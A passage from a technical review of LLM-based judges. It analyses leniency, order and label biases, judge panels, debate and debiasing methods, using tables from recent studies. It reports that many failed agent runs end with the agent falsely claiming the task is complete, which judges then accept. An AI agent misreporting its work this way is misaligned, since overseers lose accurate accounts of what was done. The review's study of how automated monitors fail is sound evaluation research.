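Some tests of judges avoid the problem by excluding faults that the judge can't see. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, start from comparisons that a judge gets right, add an irrelevant feature such as a confident tone, and count a bias only if the verdict changes. This works for features that researchers can add or remove, but not for a general habit of approving, which doesn't depend on any feature of the work.

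### Newer judges and harder cases

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (July 2026) checked 27 judges against people on a more demanding task. They collected 1,019 records of AI agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. In 57% of the records, the agent had failed its task. Three people labelled each record independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges saw the agent's reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots.

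Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, at 89.7%. It approved 91.1% of the successful runs and caught 88.9% of the failed ones, so LLM judges don't always show the extreme leniency found in the student-program study. But every judge's most common error was approving an incomplete task. Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest.

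Sun and colleagues also made a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the human labellers had disagreed, and 70% of them failures. The sensitivity and criterion in this table follow from the approval rates on that set:

| Judge | Successful runs approved | Failed runs approved | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8% | 30.3% | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | 54.5% | 1.21 | 0.72 |
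| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 35.4% | 0.32 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 90.7% | 82.8% | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 98.8% | 98.5% | 0.09 | 2.21 |

Sonnet 4.6 approved over half of the failed runs, yet it distinguished failed runs from successful ones about as well as Opus 4.8 did. (The set has only about 86 successful runs, so the difference in $d'$ between the two models means little.) A stricter threshold should fix much of Sonnet's problem but would do little for GPT-4o, which barely distinguished failures from successes. Haiku 4.5 was slightly worse at distinguishing them but leaned towards rejection, so a judge that can't detect failures doesn't necessarily approve them.

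Much of the leniency seems to come from the agent's own text. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, no more than rerunning the judge with some randomness did. Many failed runs in the hard set end with the agent stating that the task is complete. A judge that accepts this statement resembles a chatbot that agrees with a user, except that the claim comes from the work under review. Such a judge would give consistent answers to "Is it valid?" and "Is it faulty?", but both would be wrong.

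Sun and colleagues carefully checked whether judges match people, but they didn't test for acquiescence or order effects. They varied the screenshots, the text, the amount of reasoning and the randomness, but always used the same question, which asked for a verdict of success or failure.

### Examples that teach a judge to approve

A judge's prompt often includes a few examples with verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) varied how many of four examples had the verdict "yes", meaning that an answer matched the reference. Each time, Llama 3.1 8B judged the same answers about short videos, 200 from each of two datasets.

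| Examples with "yes" | Approved, NExT-QA (people: 56.5%) | Approved, MSVD-QA (people: 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4, two sets of examples | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |

With three "yes" examples, the judge wrongly approved 66 NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected 7. With one "yes" example, it approved about as many answers as people did, but largely because 33 wrong approvals and 30 wrong rejections cancelled out.

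Ahmad and colleagues argue that the judge already leaned towards approval, so "yes" examples added to the lean while "no" examples only offset it. That doesn't fit their figures well, because the "no" examples didn't lower approval on either dataset. The size of the jump is also uncertain, because they tested only one set of examples with three "yes" verdicts and its mix of questions differed from the other sets. However, a smaller test with single examples also found more approval after a "yes".

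The human labels used as the standard may themselves be too lenient. Two people labelled each answer without seeing the judge's verdict, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements by siding with the more lenient person. If it did so for all 30 disputed NExT-QA answers, both people had approved only 41.5% of all NExT-QA answers. Counting half of the disputed answers as approved would put the human rate at 49%, and the judge with balanced examples would then be about 6 points too lenient. The check balanced the verdicts in the examples but kept the examples in a fixed order, and "yes" always meant approval.

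### Why more judges add little

A majority vote helps when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. A judge that catches 25% of faulty outputs is usually wrong about them, so voting catches even fewer. If nine such judges voted independently, the majority would catch only 5 of the 100 faulty outputs in the example and approve nearly all the valid ones. Of the work it approved, 9.6% would be faulty, compared with 8% for a single judge.

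Jain and colleagues found this with real judges. A majority vote of their fourteen judges caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. A "minority veto", which rejects a comment whenever at least four judges call it invalid, did better. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and kept 95.5% of the valid ones. In the example of 1,000 outputs, those rates would leave 7.4% of the approved outputs faulty.

As estimates of a model's share of valid comments, the methods compare as follows:

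| Method | Largest error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by four judges, after the same repair | 2.8 |

The missing verdicts came mostly from judges that didn't follow the output format. Jain and colleagues used the human labels to choose four as the veto threshold, which makes the veto look more accurate than it is. On models not used to choose the threshold, the veto's largest error was 4.4 points.

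The veto is limited because the judges miss the same faults. If fourteen judges each caught 25% of faults independently, at least four would object to 48% of the faulty outputs, rather than the observed 31%, and all fourteen would miss only 2%. In fact, all fourteen missed over a quarter of the invalid comments, and no voting rule could have caught those.

A standard formula expresses this overlap as a number of independent judges. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

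$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, Apple, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each item. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, although identifying the best judge requires human labels.

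All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and on about half of these they answered "contradiction". This looks like a shared default, though not one of agreeing. But people also disagree about many of the items, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

More accurate judges don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right on over 90% of pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six leading models, including these three, was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges and had an accuracy of 90.0%. Adding five weaker models raised the equivalent to 3.8 judges but the accuracy only to 91.5%. A majority vote of the first three models alone was right on 93.3% of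 the same pairs.

Hossain and colleagues randomised which answer came first in each pair, so order can't have favoured the better answers overall. But all the judges seem to have seen a given pair in the same order. If they share a bias towards the first or second answer, they would still make mistakes on the same pairs.

Sun and colleagues found little benefit from voting either. A vote among their top three judges was about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. At least one judge in the whole pool gave the right verdict for 99% of the runs, but the votes didn't show which judge was right.

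### Judges that debate

Judges could also discuss a case instead of just voting. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested this on comparisons of two answers, where they could measure order effects. One model acted as the judge, scoring both answers and explaining its scores. A critic, encouraged to disagree, responded with its own assessment, and the judge then kept or revised its scores. After three rounds, the judge's scores decided the winner.

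The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers in each of 480 pairs from MT-Bench. In each row, the same model was both judge and critic.

| Model | Before debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B | 77% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 77% | 73% |
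| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 72% | 72% |

The judge's consistency fell after the first round of debate and didn't recover. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. Debate may instead make verdicts less repeatable, since a critic that looks for objections gives the judge new reasons to change its verdict each time. General instability would also explain why consistency fell for all four changes they tested, including lengthening one answer and telling the judge which answer most people preferred. Running the same debate twice unchanged would show how much of the drop comes from order.

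When the critic was a model altered so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it, GPT-4o mini's consistency rose to 83% after three rounds. This suggests the critic's own order bias contributes to the drop. But the altered critic was also an older model, and its objections may have been less persuasive.

These experiments varied the order of the answers, but the judge always opened and the critic always replied. The results therefore can't show whether a judge gives extra weight to whoever spoke last. Having the critic open half of the debates would test that.

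Ma and colleagues did control for order in their other design, in which a meta-judge reads several judges' separate assessments. They shuffled the assessments so that no judge always came first. Meta-judges were about as consistent as single judges when the two answers swapped places. With four assessments, GPT-4o mini reached 82% on MT-Bench and 85% on a second dataset, up from 79% on both. The judges never replied to each other, so no critic could cause a judge to change its first verdict.

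## Counterbalancing and other corrections compared

Adding judges or having them debate doesn't remove an order effect that the judges share. Asking the same judge again with the answers swapped at least shows which verdicts depend on the order, and 200 pairs are enough for a useful audit.

### An audit of 200 pairs

1. Take 200 pairs of answers from the task the judge will actually do.
2. Ask about each pair in both orders, in separate conversations, and change nothing else.
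3. Send each prompt a second time, unchanged.
4. Count how often the winner changes after a swap and how often it changes after a plain repeat.

Suppose the swaps give this result:

| Outcome over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same answer wins both times | 120 |
| The first slot wins both times | 60 |
| The second slot wins both times | 20 |

The flip rate is (60 + 20)/200, or 40%. The net bias towards the first slot is (60 − 20)/200, or 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 28.

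A sign test checks whether the pull could be luck. If neither slot had an advantage, the 80 flips should split about 40 to 40, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{80 \times 0.25} = 4.47$. The first slot won 60, so

$$z = \frac{60 - 40}{4.47} \approx 4.5$$

Chance would produce a split this uneven in fewer than one audit in 10,000.

The flip rate should be compared with how often plain repeats change the winner. A judge that picks at random also flips on about half its pairs, with a net pull near zero. A judge that favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on others could also have a net pull of zero, and only plain repeats distinguish the two. If plain repeats change the winner on 12% of pairs, the swap accounts for about 28 of the 40 points in the flip rate.

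Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call this difference the excess. If a judge picks an answer with probability $p_+$ when it comes first and $p_-$ when it comes second, the expected excess for that pair is $(p_+ - p_-)^2$, which isn't on the same scale as the net pull. A judge with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a bias of 40 points but an excess of only 16. The excess therefore understates the bias of an erratic judge, but squaring prevents opposite pulls on different pairs from cancelling.

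Skipping the repeats can reverse a comparison between judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight decision models and five language models from 2026 with swapped answers and other irrelevant changes. When they simply counted changed verdicts, the typical decision model looked more robust than the typical language model in eight of eleven tests. After they subtracted the changes that repeats also produced, it was more robust in only three.

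Pairs of identical answers are a poor test of order bias. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges two identical plain answers in both orders, and they always called a tie. The same judges showed clear order effects when one answer displayed citations. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured position bias on identical answers, found at most 0.04 in five judges, and called it negligible. Yet swapping the order of real answers changed GPT-4o's verdict on at least 11% of pairs in one of the paper's benchmarks.

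If the judge can call ties, the audit needs separate counts for flips between winners, ties in one order only, ties in both orders and stable winners, as in Zarei and colleagues' study. Otherwise a judge can look consistent just by calling ties.

### Randomizing the order or asking twice

A developer can randomize the order of the options in each pair and ask once, or ask about every pair in both orders. Both methods remove a constant order bias from the average, but they affect individual verdicts differently.

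Suppose one answer in each of the 200 pairs came from system X, which won 80 of the 120 stable pairs. X would win 70% of all pairs if its answer always came first and 50% if it always came second. Asking in both orders gives the average of these two figures, 60%. Random order also gives 60% on average, but chance typically moves the result by about 2 percentage points.

If only X's overall share matters and new pairs are easy to get, randomizing is slightly better for the same number of calls. With 400 calls, the standard error is about 2.4 points for 400 pairs in random order and 2.6 points for 200 pairs in both orders. Randomizing suits *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which used judges to rank answers from five models. An answer's chance of ranking first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on where it appeared, so the researchers randomized the order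 for every call.

Randomizing the option order isn't enough if each verdict will be used on its own, for example as a training label. In the audit, the random order would determine the label on 80 of the 200 pairs, and the data wouldn't show which ones.

Asking a judge to compare the same pair in both orders can produce conflicting verdicts. Many developers then record a tie or drop the pair, but both options discard information. Suppose a judge gives X a probability of 0.95 when X is listed first and 0.40 when it is listed second. The two verdicts conflict, but their average of 0.675 still favours X.

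Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two approaches on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Llama 3.1 8B was 56.7% accurate when its two verdicts were combined, with each tie counted as half a point, and 73.1% accurate when its probabilities were averaged before choosing. GPT-4o gained less than one point in a similar comparison, so the choice of method matters most for judges that often change their verdict when the answers swap places.

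Averaging over both option orders is easy with decision models because they already return probabilities. Lukassen and colleagues found that it changed the models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. It doubles the cost, but the typical language model judge costs 37 times as much as a decision model.

Dropping verdicts that change with option order leaves better ones. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the best of several images for each prompt. It made the same choice in every order on 46% of prompts. Its advantage over a random pick was 0.123 on those prompts, compared with 0.047 on all of them. However, dropping the other verdicts leaves more than half the prompts without one.

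### Longer lists

Two options have two possible orders, but four have 24, six have 720 and ten have more than 3.6 million. Researchers who can't test every order usually rotate the list, which takes one call per option and puts each option in each position once.

Rotation balances places but not which option comes before which:

| Call | Rotation | Balanced orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
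| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

If only options A and B are plausible and the model prefers whichever appears first, A wins three to one across the four rotations, because it comes before B in three of them. In the balanced orders, A comes before B in only two of the four, because every order also appears in reverse. Each pair of options is also adjacent in the same number of balanced orders.

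For any even number of options, the first order in such a set is A, B, the last letter, C, the second-last letter and so on. Each further order moves every letter in the previous one a step along the alphabet, with the last letter becoming A. An odd number of options needs two calls per option.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, tested these sets, known as Williams squares, on six-option exam questions. They measured how much of the variation caused by order remained after averaging six calls. For Qwen3.8-27B, rotation left 13.5% and Williams squares left 5.2%. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 11.1% and 6.6%. Six random orders left about 16% to 17%. Williams squares left less variation than rotation on all seven models.

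The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Qwen answered 64.0% of questions correctly with a single order, 68.9% with rotation and 69.6% with the balanced orders. Across all seven models, the balanced orders were 0.7 points more accurate than rotation, a difference that did not meet the significance threshold Yuan and Yuan had set in advance. Rotation therefore achieves most of the gain in accuracy, but the balanced orders require the same number of calls, so there is little reason not to use them.

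A researcher who audits a model using only rotations will also miss the order effects that rotation doesn't cancel, which made up 5% to 14% of the total in these models.

### Estimating the habit and removing it

If a model's pull towards each label is about the same on every question, a developer can measure it on a few questions and correct the rest. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, introduced the best-known version, called PriDe. It rotates the options on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions. For each label $d_i$, it averages the logarithm of the model's probability over the $n$ rotations $I$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

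$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I} \log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid I)\right)$$

Every option appears once beside every label, so the content contributes equally to each label and what remains is the habit, or prior. PriDe averages the prior over the sample. On every other question, it divides it out, where $o_i$ is the option beside label $d_i$:

$$P_{\text{debiased}}(o_i) \propto \frac{P_{\text{observed}}(d_i)}{P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)}$$

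On a two-option question, a model might give "A" a probability of 0.80 in one order and 0.50 in the other, leaving "B" with 0.20 and 0.50. Averaging the logarithms gives $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.50} = 0.632$ for "A" and $\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.50} = 0.316$ for "B", so the prior is two thirds to one third. On a new question, the model gives "A" 0.60 and "B" 0.40. Dividing by the prior gives 0.90 and 1.20, which rescale to 0.43 and 0.57, so the corrected answer is "B".

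For 1,000 questions with four options, PriDe needs 1,150 calls, compared with 4,000 for rotating the options and 24,000 for trying every order. On 20 models from 2023 and earlier, PriDe reduced the imbalance between labels more than rotating the options in only some of the questions did with the same number of calls.

With two options, dividing by the prior is the same as subtracting a constant from the log-odds, which is 0.69 in this example. PriDe is therefore exact if position bias shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every question. If position affects a judge's choice only when the content favours neither option, a prior measured mostly on easy questions will be too weak for hard ones. If the favoured position depends on the layout or the subject, as it did for many of the judges of summaries and proofs, the correction can make the bias worse.

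In Yuan and Yuan's experiment, PriDe barely changed the accuracy of two recent models, taking Qwen3.8-27B from 64.0% to 63.6% and Gemma 4 31B from 69.8% to 70.8%, while rotation added 5 to 6 percentage points to both. Besides removing a consistent bias, averaging several orders may help by smoothing out errors specific to one order.

Another approach is to measure the bias without real questions. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) repeatedly give the model a prompt with no meaningful content and record which slot it picks. They then put the right answer more often in the slots that the model rarely picks. This requires an answer key, which a judge's developer doesn't have. An empty prompt may also fail to reveal the bias, just as identical answers did. Bhatt and Ivanova tried to subtract a "yes" or "no" bias measured without a question, but this usually reversed the bias.

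### Label or place?

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues argue that models' bias toward certain options comes mainly from the labels, and that the position of an option has a smaller and less regular effect. They measured how much a model's accuracy varied with the label of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation across the four labels was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the labels, so that "B" could appear beside an option anywhere in the list, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option.

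The shuffling test is good evidence for this model because it separates the effect of an option's label from the effect of its position. The removal test is weaker because it also changes how the model answers. Even without labels, some of the other models had a strong position bias.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the bias is "positional first and token-dependent second". The models saw the four answer options for questions from Ukraine's exam for judges but not the questions themselves, so their choices could reflect little besides habit and how plausible each option sounded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first slot at similar rates with Latin letters (9.2%), Cyrillic letters (9.8%) and numbers (9.0%), but its rate for the last slot changed with the labels (41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0%, respectively).

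These two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues had also found that replacing the capital letters with lowercase letters or numbers didn't remove the bias. Ovcharov changed the symbols but kept them in their usual order, so the first label always came first. This test shows that Sonnet's avoidance of the first option isn't tied to the letter "A", but it can't rule out avoidance of whatever label means "first". It also covers only 400 questions and three models.

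*When the Judge Acts* has stronger evidence that the bias comes from an option's position, because its replacement labels had no order. With arbitrary two-character codes in place of letters, the Qwen model still picked the first image 51.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% if its choices had been spread evenly. Together with the earlier results for moral dilemmas, this suggests that whether the bias comes mainly from position or from labels depends on the model and format.

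A developer who only wants to cancel the bias doesn't need to know whether it comes from an option's position or its label. Moving the options through every position while the labels stay fixed also pairs each option with every label. Crossed designs like Huang's, which vary position and label separately, are for finding the cause.

### Which corrections helped LLM judges

In the broadest comparison of corrections, Soumik (April 2026) tested nine methods on five judges and measured how often the judges' verdicts matched human labels. The data were 400 answer pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, where the worse answer has some superficial appeal. The combined method asks for a verdict in both orders, using a prompt that includes a scoring rubric and asks for step-by-step reasoning. Methods that swap the order record a tie when the two verdicts conflict.

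| Judge | Plain prompt: MT-Bench / LLMBar | Both orders | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
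| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |

On MT-Bench, the combined method helped Claude by 11.5 points and Flash by 7.5, and reasoning alone helped Claude by about 7. These three gains remain significant after correcting for the number of tests, but Llama's gain of 4.5 points does not. Nothing clearly helped GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On LLMBar, judging each pair in both orders lowered every judge's score, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Soumik advises against swapping on such data, but the loss comes mostly from the scoring. When a judge's verdict flips with the order, the pair is scored as a tie, and every tie counts as a mistake because one answer in LLMBar is always better. With a single order, the judge would get half of these pairs right by luck. Swapping doesn't make the judge worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

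The combined method also left fewer pairs undecided. Claude's share of ties fell from 32.8% with the swap alone to 12.5%. A better prompt therefore makes swapping more useful, because fewer verdicts conflict.

Telling the judge to ignore the order is the simplest correction, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it alongside swapping, but little evidence suggests it works. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly, the standard deviation across labels rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on a set of science questions.

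Every prompt in Lukassen and colleagues' study told the judge to ignore the order, yet all eight decision models had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24 points. Two language models from 2024 had excesses of 37 and 21 points, and none of the five from 2026 had more than 6. The instruction may work better on the newer models, but the study had no version without it, so the improvement could have come entirely from training. The newer models' low figures may not carry over to harder material, such as the machine-learning experiments in *Tampered ML*. There, the order still often changed the choice of capable 2026 models.

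### What balancing can't repair

Counterbalancing can't recover a judgment the model never made. A judge that always picks whichever option comes first ends up with a 50–50 split, the same as a judge with no preference.

When the right answers are known, Ovcharov's method measures how much a model's choices depend on the content of the options rather than their position. It puts the right answer in each of the four slots in turn and adds up the four accuracies. A model that ignores the content picks each slot at a fixed rate, so its accuracies add up to 100%, however strongly it favors one slot. With the question hidden, Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the answer came first and 65.0% when it came last. Its total was 143%, so it used some information from the options despite its strong position bias. GPT-5.6's total was 201%. Amazon's Nova Pro reached 109%, which isn't clearly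 above 100%.

GPT-5.6's total also illustrates the other limit of balancing, which is that reordering cannot remove cues in the wording of the options. The model was right about half the time without seeing the question, because the right option often sounded more like real law than the others, and that cue moves with the option.

The same is true of any bias that is the same in every version of the question. Soumik gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. In a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time. Swapping the order of the answers barely changed this preference. A judge that always picks the formatted answer will have a flip rate of zero and pass the audit.

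### When to use a different method

Scoring answers one at a time avoids order bias between candidates, and it suits small judges. In Wang and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B was 79.3% accurate when it scored answers separately and 74.2% accurate when it chose between two answers in both orders. GPT-4o was more accurate when choosing, at 90.5% compared with 88.0%. Each separate score was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave them. Using only Llama's most probable score produced ties in 35% of pairs and lowered its accuracy to 72.2%.

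Separate scoring also takes far fewer model calls when there are many candidates. Ten answers need ten calls, while comparing every pair in both orders needs 90. The order of the scores in the rubric still needs balancing.

Allowing the judge to abstain makes sense when recording no winner is better than recording an arbitrary one, for example in preference data. Zarei and colleagues' results suggest that an "Equal" option works better if the judge also reflects on each answer before comparing them. Abstention is a bad fit for a system that has to act on every case, unless someone handles the cases the judge leaves open.

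When a judge's verdict on a pair flips and one answer really is better, a single verdict is wrong half the time. Sending the pair to a person who can settle the matter is therefore worthwhile if the check costs less than half as much as a mistake. In the audit, that would mean sending 80 of the 200 pairs to people.

If a judge returns probabilities, a developer can make fewer second calls by swapping only the uncertain pairs. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, irrelevant changes flipped 30% of the verdicts to which the decision models gave a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The developer would first need to check that confidence predicts flips for that judge, because it hardly did for one of the small models that Shaik and colleagues tested. People should also review a sample of the 120 stable pairs, where a preference for formatting would otherwise go unnoticed.
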